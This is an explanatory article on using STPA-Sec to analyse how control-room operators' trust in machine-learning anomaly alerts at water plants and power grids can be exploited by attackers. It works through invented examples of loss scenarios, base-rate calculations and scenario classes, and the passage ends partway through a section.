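# Operators' trust in machine-learning alarms in STPA-Sec analyses of plants and grids

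## Control rooms, learned alerts and STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec is a method for finding how an attacker could push a controlled system, such as a water plant or a power grid, into an outcome unacceptable to its owners and users. The analysis covers the machinery, the software and the people who operate them. Operators increasingly get some of their information from a *learned detector*, a machine-learning model that flags plant or network data unlike its training data. They must decide how much to trust it, and an attacker can exploit either too much trust or too little.

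### One operator and one plant

A control-room operator rarely handles the process directly. Screens show measured values and the state of equipment, such as tank levels, flows and chemical concentrations in a water plant, or voltages, line loads and breaker positions on a grid. Automatic controllers make the minute-by-minute adjustments, but the operator can start and stop equipment, change a setpoint (the target that a controller works towards), take over from the controller by hand, or send a colleague out to look. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes that operators now supervise automation, which takes more thought than following a fixed procedure. She says that operators who do the wrong thing are often confused about the state of the system, and she expects AI in process control to make this worse.

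In an invented example, a drinking-water plant has a single operator on shift. A dosing controller reads the disinfectant concentration from a sensor in the treated water and adjusts a pump to hold that concentration at its setpoint. The operator supervises the controller and can override it. A learned detector monitors the plant's sensors and pumps and alerts the operator when their combined readings look unusual. The detector cannot stop a pump or move a valve, so any protection it gives depends on how the operator responds.

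### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA-Sec is derived from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older techniques such as fault tree analysis mostly trace accidents to component failures. Leveson instead attributes accidents to inadequate control, meaning that the people and machines in charge of a process do not keep it within safe limits. This can happen even when every component works.

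Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and gas built up. A protection system then worked as designed and shut the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas inside. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. According to Leveson, no physical control failed before the vessels burst. There were alarms, but the operators expected them during a start-up and took them for normal.

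Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the method's handbook, divide an STPA analysis into four steps.

The analyst begins with the purpose, which means naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For the water plant, one of each will do:

- **Loss:** people who drink the water fall ill.
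- **Hazard:** water leaves the plant with a disinfectant concentration outside its permitted limits.

The analysis focuses on the hazard because the plant's staff can control what leaves the site, but not who drinks the water or how frail those people are. The handbook also warns against including a cause in the hazard. "The dosing pump fails" would be a poor hazard here because it leaves out the case in which a working pump responds correctly to a false reading.

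The analyst next draws the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers, the control actions they send down, the feedback they receive, and the controlled process at the bottom. A controller can be a person or a machine. Each has a *process model*, its internal representation of the system it controls, and a *control algorithm*, the rules or judgement it uses to choose actions based on that model. In the water plant, the operator is above the dosing controller, which is above the pump and the water. The learned detector's messages are part of the operator's feedback. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that its messages are true or that anyone acts on them.

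In the third step, the analyst identifies when each control action would be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* leads to a hazard in a stated context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or continues it for the wrong length of time. At the water plant, one such action is the operator not overriding automatic dosing while the concentration is outside its limits. The context must be the true state of the plant. The analyst considers the operator's beliefs about that state in the last step, when writing *loss scenarios*, which describe the causes of an unsafe control action or a hazard. For example, the operator may have left the dosing alone because the screen wrongly showed a normal concentration. The analyst then derives a *constraint* from the scenario, which is a requirement on a controller, display or procedure that prevents the scenario from occurring.

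Leveson and Thomas insist that STPA considers worst cases, so an analyst should not strike an unsafe control action off the list just because a safeguard would probably catch it. The water plant's learned detector is such a safeguard. An analyst therefore cannot dismiss a case of wrong dosing by assuming that the detector would have raised an alert and the operator would have believed it.

### What STPA-Sec adds

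Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, presented at a computer-security conference. They observed that safety and security specialists both try to prevent losses but showed little sign of sharing their advances. They proposed shifting attention from the threat, as the immediate cause of a loss, to the system structure that let the threat do damage. Security, operations and domain experts do the analysis together, from the top down.

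In practice, STPA-Sec leaves most of the STPA procedure unchanged. When analysts develop loss scenarios, they also ask whether an adversary could have produced each cause. The false concentration on the operator's screen may come from a sensor that has drifted or from an attacker who has substituted a false value. The analysis should include both causes, which lead the operator to the same wrong belief.

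Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, concludes that intention matters little to prevention. She cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. The operator may have thought that the centrifuges were turning below their maximum speed, or the control software may have had an incorrect value for their speed. The remedies, such as a mechanical limiter or an analogue speed gauge, would have been the same whether the cause was an honest error or deliberate deception.

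The argument is convincing for a mechanical limiter, which holds the speed down no matter who sent the command. It is weaker for a safeguard that works only some of the time. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, a chapter of the same book, point out that accidents recur and so leave usable statistics, whereas attackers keep inventing new tactics. A learned detector is a statistical safeguard, so its record against past attacks may be a poor guide to how it will perform against the next one.

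### Alarms and learned alerts

Control rooms had alarms long before they had learned detectors. An *alarm* tells the operator about an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", in the industry standards' wording as reproduced by the consultancy exida in *When is an alarm not an alarm*. The simplest kind goes off when a measured value passes a fixed limit. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), calls this an "absolute alarm". *Applying alarm management* (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) describes a basic alarm as a trigger value with an optional delay and deadband. The deadband is the margin by which the value must recover before the alarm clears, which stops the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when the value hovers around the limit.

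An operator who gets a low-disinfectant alarm at the water plant therefore knows which quantity is wrong and which limit it has crossed. If the alarm is well designed, the operator also knows what to do about it.

Engineers train a learned detector on a long record of normal operation, and many such detectors learn to forecast or reconstruct the plant's readings. In use, the detector compares live readings with its forecast or reconstruction. A large gap produces a high score, and a score above a threshold produces an *alert*, which is any message from the learned detector to a person. Engineers often set the threshold so that only a small fraction of the scores on normal data would exceed it. An alert therefore shows the operator that a combination of readings is rare, but the cause might be an attack, a leaking pipe, a newly calibrated sensor or a heatwave that raises demand for water.

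The record of normal operation is also a weak point. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised logs and manipulated plant records among the ways training data can be corrupted. A detector trained on such data could treat an attack as ordinary operation.

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes two choices for an operator who receives such a message: ignore what may be a critical warning, or order a costly shutdown on blind faith in an algorithm. In practice the operator can usually do something in between, such as taking a water sample, but that takes time and attention that a lone operator also needs for other work. The same paper warns of "alert fatigue", in which operators end up ignoring the detector or switching it off.

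Some newer detectors do indicate where to look. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used a language model to write a set of physical checks for a water network, such as that a pump must have no flow when it is off. Software then fitted the checks to normal data without further use of the language model. They compared the resulting detector with six established ones on BATADAL, a public benchmark with hourly readings of 43 signals from a water distribution network. On the test data, the new detector traced every attack it detected to the component under attack. An operator given the name of a pump must still work out what has happened to it and how to respond.

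### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Three numbers describe how a detector behaves in a given plant. The *hit rate* is the share of attack periods in which the detector raises an alert. The *false-alarm rate* (the traditional name, although the signals here are alerts) is the share of normal periods in which it raises one. The *base rate* is the share of all periods in which an attack is under way, and it depends on the plant and its attackers, not on the detector.

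With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and B for the base rate, Bayes's theorem gives the share of alerts that are true:

H × B / (H × B + F × (1 − B))

Suppose the water plant's detector checks the data once an hour, and an attack is under way for ten of 10,000 hours (about fourteen months), a base rate of 0.1 percent. If the detector has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, it raises alerts in eight of the ten attack hours and in about 200 of the 9,990 normal ones. Only about one alert in 26 is true.

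The detector is silent for roughly 9,792 hours, and an attack is under way in only two of them. If the hit rate fell from 80 percent to 20 percent, that number would rise to eight, and more than 99.9 percent of the silent hours would still be free of attacks. An operator could work with this detector for a year and have almost no way to tell from experience whether it was good or bad.

Benchmarks can hide this because they contain many attacks. The BATADAL test data include seven in three months, each lasting at least a day, so the base rate is at least 7 percent. On these data, the strongest of the six established detectors compared by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues was right in nine out of ten of the hours it flagged. In a plant where attacks are rare, a detector with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would be right in a far smaller share of the hours it flagged.

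The average hit rate can also mislead. For that same detector it was 35 percent over the whole test, but the rate varied widely between attacks. The detector flagged two unconcealed attacks from start to finish, but it flagged the four attacks that hid their effects behind plausible readings for only 17 to 30 percent of the time. The new detector flagged those four for 82 to 99 percent of the time, but it flagged another attack, in which the reported tank level stayed within its normal band, for only about a fifth of its duration. Intention does matter here, because an attacker who can choose the method can pick one that the detector often misses. A good benchmark score therefore cannot rule out a loss scenario.

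### Reliance and compliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting because the system has raised an alert, and *reliance* is taking no action because it is silent. The distinction came out of an experiment he reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students looked for a signal on a screen with the help of a warning indicator, which was more trustworthy in some conditions than in others. They adjusted only partly to its quality and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Those warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the information the students were judging. The results suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, and Meyer built the distinction into a general framework in *Conceptual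 issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). The experiment tested students, not control-room operators, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The two terms still suit a control room, because acting on an alert and doing nothing when there is none are separate decisions, and the word "trust" covers both.

An attacker can exploit both reliance and compliance. Relying on the detector causes no trouble on almost every shift, so operators come to rely on it more whether or not it is reliable, and they will be just as confident during an attack that raises no alert. Compliance can weaken because of false alerts. At the water plant, an operator who checks every alert will find nothing wrong 25 times out of 26, and could reasonably start checking more slowly or less often. The detector's ordinary errors may be enough to cause this without an attacker triggering any false alerts.

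One strategy is for the attacker to keep the detector silent while the dosing goes wrong, so that the operator relies on the silence and doesn't correct the dosing. The other is to attack when the operator has seen so many false alerts that they no longer respond to a true one.

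## Describing the operator as a controller

An attacker can keep the detector silent or wait until the operator has stopped responding to its alarms. Both attacks work because of what the operator believes. A control structure that shows the operator as an empty box leaves out those beliefs, so the analyst needs to add them before writing loss scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas work from responsibilities towards feedback. The analyst first decides what the controller is responsible for, which control actions it needs for that, and what it must know to choose among them. The analyst then asks what feedback would supply that knowledge. In their aircraft example, the flight crew must disable the automatic brake unit if it malfunctions, so the crew needs to know about a malfunction and the unit has to report its faults. An analyst who began with the existing screens would be more likely to overlook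 information that no screen provides.

### The operator's responsibilities and feedback

For the invented water plant, four responsibilities are enough.

| Responsibility | Control action | What the operator must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an overdose | Stop dosing | The true concentration; whether the pump is running | Disinfectant sensor; pump status |
| Take over when automatic dosing goes wrong | Switch to manual and set the pump rate | The true concentration; the water flow; whether the dosing controller is working | Disinfectant sensor; flow meter; the controller's fault messages |
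| Check doubtful readings | Order a hand sample | Whether the sensor is accurate | Alerts; calibration records; customer complaints |
| Report suspected attacks | Call security | Whether someone may be tampering with the plant | Alerts; messages from the security team |

A hand sample is water that a technician collects after treatment and tests with a portable meter. The technician phones in the result, so an attacker who falsifies the sensor's signal does not necessarily falsify this result.

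Calling security is harder to classify because the operator has no authority over the security team. Leveson and Thomas treat a pilot's declaration of an emergency as feedback to air traffic control, even though the controllers must respond to it. By that reasoning, the operator's call is also feedback. Leveson and Thomas add that such mislabelling rarely changes the results, since the analyst would later find the same problem as missing or delayed feedback. Here the call counts as a control action so that the analyst examines it alongside the operator's other choices.

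The analyst should also record whether the operator may take each action without someone else's approval. Harrington (2025) points out in an MIT master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, that a controller without the authority to take the right action will make an unsafe decision no matter how good the feedback is. If the plant requires a manager's approval for manual dosing, an operator who understands the situation may still spend hours at night trying to reach the manager.

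Leveson and Thomas advise against vague labels on the diagram's arrows, such as "Feedback" or "Status". For the learned detector, "alert: unusual combination of readings" is better, but it leaves out the most common case, in which no alert arrives. An operator may take an empty alert list to mean that all is well, but the list is also empty when the detector has stopped running. The diagram therefore needs a separate arrow for the detector's condition, or a note that the operator gets no such feedback.

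### Beliefs about the plant and beliefs about the detector

Leveson and Thomas call a person's process model a mental model. They divide it into beliefs about the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other controllers. The water-plant operator has beliefs about the concentration and flow, about whether dosing is automatic or manual, about customer demand and the quality of the incoming water, and about what the technician and the security team are doing.

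The learned detector counts as automation, but "the operator trusts the detector" is too vague to analyse. It combines at least four beliefs, and an operator can be right about some of them and wrong about others:

- **Is it running?** The detector may have stopped, or lost its connection to some of the sensors.
- **What does it cover?** At the example plant it reads the sensors and pumps but not the dosing controller's settings. It could detect a changed setpoint only through the effect on the readings.
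- **How often are its alerts right?** About one time in 26, on the rates assumed earlier.
- **Would it catch an attack?** In 80 percent of attack hours on average, but far less often for some kinds of attack.

Operators can learn from experience how often the alerts are right, provided that someone investigates them and reports back. Attacks are too rare for operators to learn from experience whether the detector would catch one, so they have to base that belief on training, colleagues or the vendor. The company that bought the detector may not know either. According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, buyers cannot know which performance measure a vendor optimised for. That choice affects whether the product catches subtle attacks or floods the control room with false alerts.

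Beliefs about the detector matter most when other evidence points to trouble. Suppose that several customers complain about the taste of the water, and the operator thinks an attack on the dosing is as likely as not. At its latest hourly check, the detector raised no alert. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Bayes's theorem gives the new odds of an attack:

odds after the silence = odds before × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

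With a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the detector's silence lowers the odds of an attack from 1 to about 0.2, a probability of 17 percent. That is easily enough to justify a hand sample. An operator who believes the hit rate is 99 percent would calculate 1 percent and might leave the dosing alone. If the hit rate for this kind of attack is really 20 percent, the correct probability is 45 percent. If the detector has stopped running, its silence carries no information and the probability stays at 50 percent.

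Few operators would do this calculation on shift. The analyst can use it to see that the same complaints and empty alert list justify quite different actions, depending on facts about the detector that the operator may never have learned.

### What the human-controller extensions add

Listing an operator's beliefs does not explain how the operator came to hold them or why they led to a particular action. In the MIT thesis *Engineering for humans* (2017), France notes that STPA requires analysts to consider how conditions in the system lead to human "errors" but gives little guidance on why people behave as they do. Leveson supervised that thesis and two others, by Thornberry and Harrington, meant to provide such guidance.

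In *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thornberry (2014) added two categories of cause, for a total of five. The first, flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, covers both an operator who never notices an alert and one who sees it but takes it for a sensor fault. The analyst has to ask about both, because a louder alert would help only the operator who didn't notice it.

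Thornberry's other addition is "inappropriate affordance of action". In ecological psychology, an affordance is an action that a person's surroundings enable or invite. If dismissing an alert takes one click but arranging a hand sample takes two phone calls, the control room invites the operator to dismiss the alert. The analyst asks which actions the equipment makes easy and whether those actions are safe in the plant's present state.

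Thornberry also reorganised three of the five categories around process states, meaning the properties of the system and its environment that affect whether an action is safe. For a switch to manual dosing, these would include the true concentration and the water flow. For each state, the analyst asks how the operator could find out about it. Thornberry reworked an earlier STPA analysis of In-Trail Procedure, a proposed aircraft manoeuvre, with the extended method and found additional causes and new instances of unsafe control actions.

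France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, ask why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate to the person who took it. They use scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 to study how pilots control pitch while recovering from a stall. In Leveson and Thomas's account of that accident, ice on a pressure probe left the autopilot without an airspeed reading, so it shut off. The fly-by-wire controls stayed on, but without their usual stall protection. A pilot who still counted on that protection could have thought it safe to raise the nose.

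Similarly, an operator at the water plant who thinks the detector covers the dosing controller's settings has a reason to leave a suspicious dose alone. The analyst works back from the unsafe action to the beliefs that would make it look sensible, and then to the source of those beliefs.

Leveson and Thomas write that people update their beliefs from displays, messages from other controllers, training and what they see or feel for themselves. People also update their beliefs when they issue commands. An operator who has pressed "manual" will probably assume that the pump is now in manual, even if the command never reached it. An STPA-Sec analysis can usefully mark which of these sources an attacker could alter. For example, an attacker may be able to falsify the readings on every screen in the control room, but a technician standing beside the pump can still see whether it is turning.

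France's thesis also compared four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. A plant could compare detector designs in the same way. If a future detector could switch dosing to manual by itself, the operator would need to know that it had done so, which the present design does not require.

Harrington extends France's work to the managers and organisations above the operator. The resulting model of a human controller has six parts: responsibilities, decision-making, a mental model, information processing, a current goal, and inputs from other people and equipment. The model has a goal in place of the operating mode used for software, because people respond to the same information differently depending on what they are trying to achieve. An operator struggling to keep up with demand on a hot afternoon may treat an alert as a nuisance, but might order a sample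 at once after hearing of an attack on a neighbouring utility.

Harrington turns the model into templates for loss scenarios, some of which closely fit a learned detector. In one, a controller who must verify information before acting on it rarely finds an error, so they skip the check to save time. In another, the controller knows something needs doing but believes a colleague has already done it. The analyst can put the operator and the detector into each template and ask whether the result could happen at this plant.

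The templates are for teams without much training in human factors, but Leveson and Thomas strongly recommend that human-factors experts take part when scenarios involve people, and they warn against using their own model as a checklist. An expert is the better choice where the plant can get one. A team can use a template to see that an operator might skip a check, but not to learn how often operators do or what would stop them. The three theses and France and Thomas's paper drew their demonstrations from aviation, parking and healthcare. Their questions apply well enough to a control room, but a plant has to answer them for itself.

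### Who else belongs in the diagram

The operator depends on people who chose the detector, set its threshold and decide what happens to its alerts. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting these systems, asking how they currently handle alarms and what they think of using AI to do so. Their use of "alarms" includes what this account calls alerts. AI-based detection is still uncommon in practice. The same researchers' poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees. The findings are therefore better evidence about the organisation around an operator than about an operator's own judgement during a shift.

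The poster divides the work into three stages: setting up the detection system before an incident, diagnosing and responding to alarms during it, and adjusting the alarm system afterwards. The interviewees' tasks included coordinating operators' responses and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. A diagram with only the operator and the plant would leave out most of this work.

At the water plant, a control engineer chooses the detector's threshold, and the vendor trains and updates the model. Leveson and Thomas mention that manufacturers can update an aircraft's software without involving the pilot or even the airline's maintenance staff. A vendor who retrains the detector could likewise change what it catches while the operator's beliefs about it stay the same. The diagram should show the vendor's control over the detector and how, if at all, the operator learns of a change.

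A system integrator, the contractor that assembles and configures the control equipment, may belong there too. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian integrators, points to an earlier interview study of plant owners, which acknowledged that owners see only part of how security measures reach a plant.

During an incident, the operator works with the technician, the shift manager and the security team. If both the operator and the security team receive the detector's alerts, the operator can judge whether the dosing makes sense while the security team checks the network for an intruder. Leveson and Thomas note that controllers working in parallel can act quickly but may each make assumptions about what the other is doing. The operator may wait for security to call, while security assumes that the operator hasn't called because nothing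 is wrong. The diagram needs an arrow between the operator and the security team, labelled with what each must tell the other.

Diagnosis is the part of the response that most needs to be assigned to someone. Fung and colleagues found that practitioners often struggle with tasks beyond detecting an anomaly, and diagnosis was their main example. Diagnosis requires finding out why the readings are unusual, which detection does not. In an earlier paper, *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), the same three researchers observed that learned detectors do not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated.

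Automatic control can make the cause of unusual behaviour harder to find. If an attacker makes the disinfectant sensor read low, the dosing controller makes the pump add more disinfectant. The pump then looks abnormal, although it is following the controller's commands and the false reading comes from the sensor. *Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025), a study with 52 industrial security professionals, found that signs of an attack can also resemble normal fluctuations or failing equipment.

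Software that points to the likely source of an alert can help, but someone still has to combine the operator's knowledge of the process, the engineer's knowledge of the instruments and the security team's knowledge of the network. If the diagram doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone, it will probably fall to the operator, who has the least time for it.

Fung and colleagues also identified low trust in vendors' technology and limited data collection as barriers to adopting AI. They recommend that vendors use interactive pilot projects to demonstrate how their models work, which suggests that practitioners want to see this before they depend on a model. A power-grid security researcher in Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* likewise describes the lack of explanations as a major barrier.

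This distrust may keep a detector out of the control room, but it offers little protection once the detector is installed. An engineer who doubted the vendor's figures before the purchase may never have told the operators, and a year of uneventful shifts will not lead them to question the figures. The people who review the alerts afterwards also need information from the operators. Unless operators report which alerts were false, the engineer who sets the threshold will not find out that 25 out of 26 are.

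### The operator's unsafe control actions

After describing the people and the feedback, the analyst checks each of the operator's control actions for contexts in which it would lead to water leaving the plant with disinfectant levels outside the limits. The table sorts these contexts by the four types of unsafe control action.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
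|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop dosing | The pump is pushing the concentration above its upper limit | The concentration is within its limits and water is flowing to customers | Overdosed water has already left the plant | Dosing stays off after the concentration has fallen to its lower limit |
| Switch to manual | Automatic dosing is keeping the concentration outside its limits | Automatic dosing is keeping the concentration within its limits, and the manual pump rate is wrong for the flow | Water outside the limits has already left the plant | The operator returns to automatic while the sensor is still inaccurate |
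| Order a hand sample | The sensor shows a normal concentration but the true one is outside its limits | An overdosing pump needs shutting off by hand, and the sample takes away the only technician | The result arrives after the water has left the plant | Does not apply |
| Call security | An attacker is altering the dosing or its readings | None found | The concentration is outside its limits and the operator calls before correcting the dose | Does not apply |

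The last column does not apply to samples and calls because each is a single request with no duration. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to double-check any such gap. An entry of "None found" can also be challenged. The call does not change the dose, but the security team might respond by disconnecting the dosing controller. That would be an unsafe control action by the security team and would go in a separate table.

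Stopping the dosing can be unsafe, and so can failing to stop it, so the operator cannot treat stopping as the safe choice when in doubt. If a false alert persuades the operator to stop correct dosing, under-treated water will reach customers even if the pump, the sensor and the dosing controller have no fault. If the plant told operators to stop dosing at every alert, false alerts alone would make them stop about once every 50 hours.

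In a transmission-grid control room, the operator monitors the power flowing through each line. The operator can order generators to change their output, or disconnect a line by opening its breakers. If the hazard is a line carrying more power than its limit, two entries might read:

- The operator does not order a change in generation while a line is above its limit.
- The operator disconnects a healthy line while neighbouring lines are close to their limits.

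A learned detector could contribute to two kinds of operator error. If it misses a falsified line reading, the operator may see no reason to change the generators' output. If it raises a false alert about a healthy line, the operator may disconnect that line, which shifts its power to the remaining lines and may overload them.

### True conditions and mistaken beliefs

These contexts all describe the plant or grid as it really is, as STPA requires. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the rule with an aircraft's automatic brakes. "Provides Brake command during normal takeoff" is a correct entry. An entry saying that the brake unit gives the command when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing would be incorrect, because that belief is a possible cause of the unsafe control action.

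An analyst who is thinking about trust in a detector can easily make this mistake:

- **Incorrect:** The operator does not switch to manual when the operator wrongly believes that the detector would have caught a dosing error.
- **Correct:** The operator does not switch to manual while automatic dosing is keeping the concentration outside its limits.

The incorrect version covers only one cause. An operator might also leave the dosing unchanged because of a false reading on the screen, an urgent alarm elsewhere or a manager who has not yet approved the change. The water would be just as unsafe, but these cases would not fit the entry, so the analyst might never consider them.

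The mistake also carries over into the controller constraint, which Leveson and Thomas obtain by inverting the unsafe control action. The correct entry becomes "the operator must switch to manual when automatic dosing is keeping the concentration outside its limits". To comply, the operator has to know the true concentration, so the analyst can check the diagram for feedback that provides it when the sensor is wrong. The incorrect entry becomes a requirement that the operator not hold a mistaken belief, which nobody can follow on purpose.

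The detector's silence is a borderline case, better left for the loss scenario, where the analyst can describe it together with what the operator took it to mean. "While the detector is silent" would be a legitimate context, because whether the detector has raised an alert is a fact about the system. But the dose is no safer when the detector does raise an alert, and adding the phrase would exclude the operator who sees the alert and ignores it.

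## Writing trust into a loss scenario

After listing the operator's unsafe control actions, the analyst writes loss scenarios to explain them. Leveson and Thomas divide scenarios into two groups. In the first, a controller gives an unsafe control action or withholds a necessary one. In the second, the controller acts correctly but the equipment carries out the action badly or not at all. An operator's trust in a learned detector belongs mainly to the first group.

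According to the handbook, the most common mistake is listing single causes instead of writing a scenario. For the water plant, such a list might read "sensor falsified, detector silent, operator busy". All three may be true, but the list doesn't show how they combine. A busy operator might still have checked the dose if the detector had raised an alert, and an operator with more time might have noticed something odd even without an alert.

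### From the action to the belief

Take one of the operator's unsafe control actions: the operator does not stop dosing while the pump is pushing the concentration above its upper limit. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might behave this way:

- The controller fails physically.
- Its control algorithm is inadequate.
- Another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, as when a manager tells the operator to keep dosing.
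- Its process model is wrong.

To find a faulty process model, the analyst asks what belief would make it sensible for the operator to leave the pump on. The operator might believe that the concentration is within its limits, that the pump has already stopped, that the concentration will soon come down by itself, or that the technician is dealing with it. The handbook includes beliefs about past and future states as well as the present one. Each belief leads to a different scenario, because different information would have corrected it.

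### From the belief to the feedback

The analyst next asks how the operator came to believe this. The handbook gives four causes of an inadequate process model, and each can occur at the water plant.

| Cause | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|
| The controller receives incorrect feedback | The screen shows a normal concentration during an overdose |
| The controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it | The detector raises a true alert, and the operator takes it for a sensor fault |
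| The controller does not receive feedback when needed | A true alert arrives after the overdosed water has left the plant |
| The necessary feedback does not exist | No display shows whether the detector is running |

A detector that raises no alert during an attack could go in any of the first three rows. If an empty alert list means "no attack", the list is incorrect. If an alert should have arrived, the feedback is missing. Strictly speaking, the empty list is correct because no score has crossed the threshold, and the operator has read too much into it. The first two readings suggest improving the detector, while the third suggests explaining to operators what an empty list means. The analyst should record which reading the scenario uses.

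Leveson and Thomas also require the analyst to explain why the feedback was inadequate. Their example is an aircraft whose automatic brakes do not come on after landing. The brake unit operates as if the aircraft were still in the air because it has received no touchdown signal. In their handbook, they mark this version as unfinished, then complete it with possible reasons for the missing signal. For example, the wheels may slide on a wet runway instead of turning fast enough to register a landing.

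The same steps for the water plant give:

1. **Unsafe control action:** the operator does not stop dosing while the pump is pushing the concentration above its upper limit.
2. **Belief:** the concentration is within its limits.
3. **Feedback:** the screen shows a normal concentration, and the detector has raised no alert.
4. **Reasons for the feedback:** the sensor has drifted, or an attacker has replaced its signal. The detector uses the same signal and finds nothing unusual in the combined readings.

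The last step shows, as a list of causes would not, that the detector's silence depends partly on the sensor's false reading. The operator may count the sensor and the detector as two independent sources that agree, and so take the silence as stronger support than it is.

To cover security, the handbook adds questions about an adversary. For a flaw in the control algorithm, the analyst asks whether and how an adversary could introduce it. For feedback, the analyst asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept the information, or learn what it contains. An analyst could easily overlook the last possibility at the water plant, where an attacker who can read the detector's alerts knows whether the operator has received a warning.

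These questions work well for a signal that is currently wrong, but they are harder to use for tracing an operator's opinion of the detector back to training, the vendor or past alerts. The handbook's phrase "feedback and other information" covers all three, but an analyst who looks only at the live signals on the diagram will miss them.

### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Working backwards from an action to its causes depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, developed a more formal procedure in response to complaints that scenario writing felt "ad-hoc". In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024), he derives four classes of scenario from every unsafe control action, each with a fixed sentence pattern. The table applies the patterns for a withheld action to the overdosing pump.

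| Class | General pattern | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller receives an input that correctly indicates the context but does not give the action | The operator receives correct information about the overdose and leaves the pump on |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The context is true, but the controller's inputs do not adequately indicate it | The pump is overdosing, the screen shows a normal concentration and the detector is silent |
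| 3. Unsafe control execution | The controller gives the action, but the process does not receive it | The operator orders the pump to stop, but the command never reaches it |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The process receives the action but does not respond as it should | The pump receives the command and keeps running |

The slides call classes 3 and 4 "Unsafe Control Execution" and "Unsafe Process Behavior". A second set of slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), uses "Inadequate" instead of "Unsafe" but defines the classes the same way.

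If giving the action is unsafe, the patterns for classes 3 and 4 are reversed. In class 3, the operator does not order the pump to stop, but the pump receives a stop command anyway, perhaps from an attacker. In class 4, the pump stops without receiving a command.

Trust in the detector mainly concerns classes 1 and 2, but it can also matter after a class 3 or class 4 event. Suppose the operator orders the pump to stop and it keeps running. If the detector raises no alert, the operator may conclude that the command worked and not send the technician to shut off the pump by hand. The analyst would record not sending the technician as a separate unsafe control action with its own four classes.

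Thomas has the analyst look for solutions as soon as the broad scenarios are written, before going into detail. If more detail is needed, the analyst can ask people who know the system why a scenario might happen. In one real project, this took under 15 minutes for a class of scenarios. For a more rigorous search, Thomas provides a general model of a controller with six places to look: its responsibilities, its decision-making, its process model, its interpretation of inputs, its current state, and any other inputs.

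Class 2 also has a useful method for finding causes in which nothing has failed. Thomas applies it to the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. As it descended, its legs unfolded and shook the sensors in its footpads. The sensors responded as designed, but the computer registered their signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Thomas starts from the false touchdown signal and assumes that the sensor worked. The vibration must then have exceeded the sensor's limit, so the analyst asks what could shake the footpads before landing, and one answer is the unfolding of the legs.

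An analyst can treat a silent detector in the same way. If it worked as designed and raised no alert, its score must have been below the threshold. The analyst then asks how that could happen while the concentration was outside its limits. False readings might agree with one another, the training data might have contained similar periods, or the tampering might affect something that the detector does not monitor. None of these requires the detector to malfunction, so testing that it runs properly would not rule them out.

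Thomas reports that in every application, including projects on aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and online software, the procedure found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. This is encouraging, but Thomas developed the procedure, and the slides do not count how many scenarios each method found. Some of the improvement may come from examining a system a second time. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

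### True alerts, silence and conflicting inputs

If the detector raises a true alert and the operator dismisses it, the scenario is class 1, because the operator received correct feedback but made an unsafe decision. If the detector raises no alert and the sensor reading is false, the scenario is class 2, because nothing the operator received showed the overdose.

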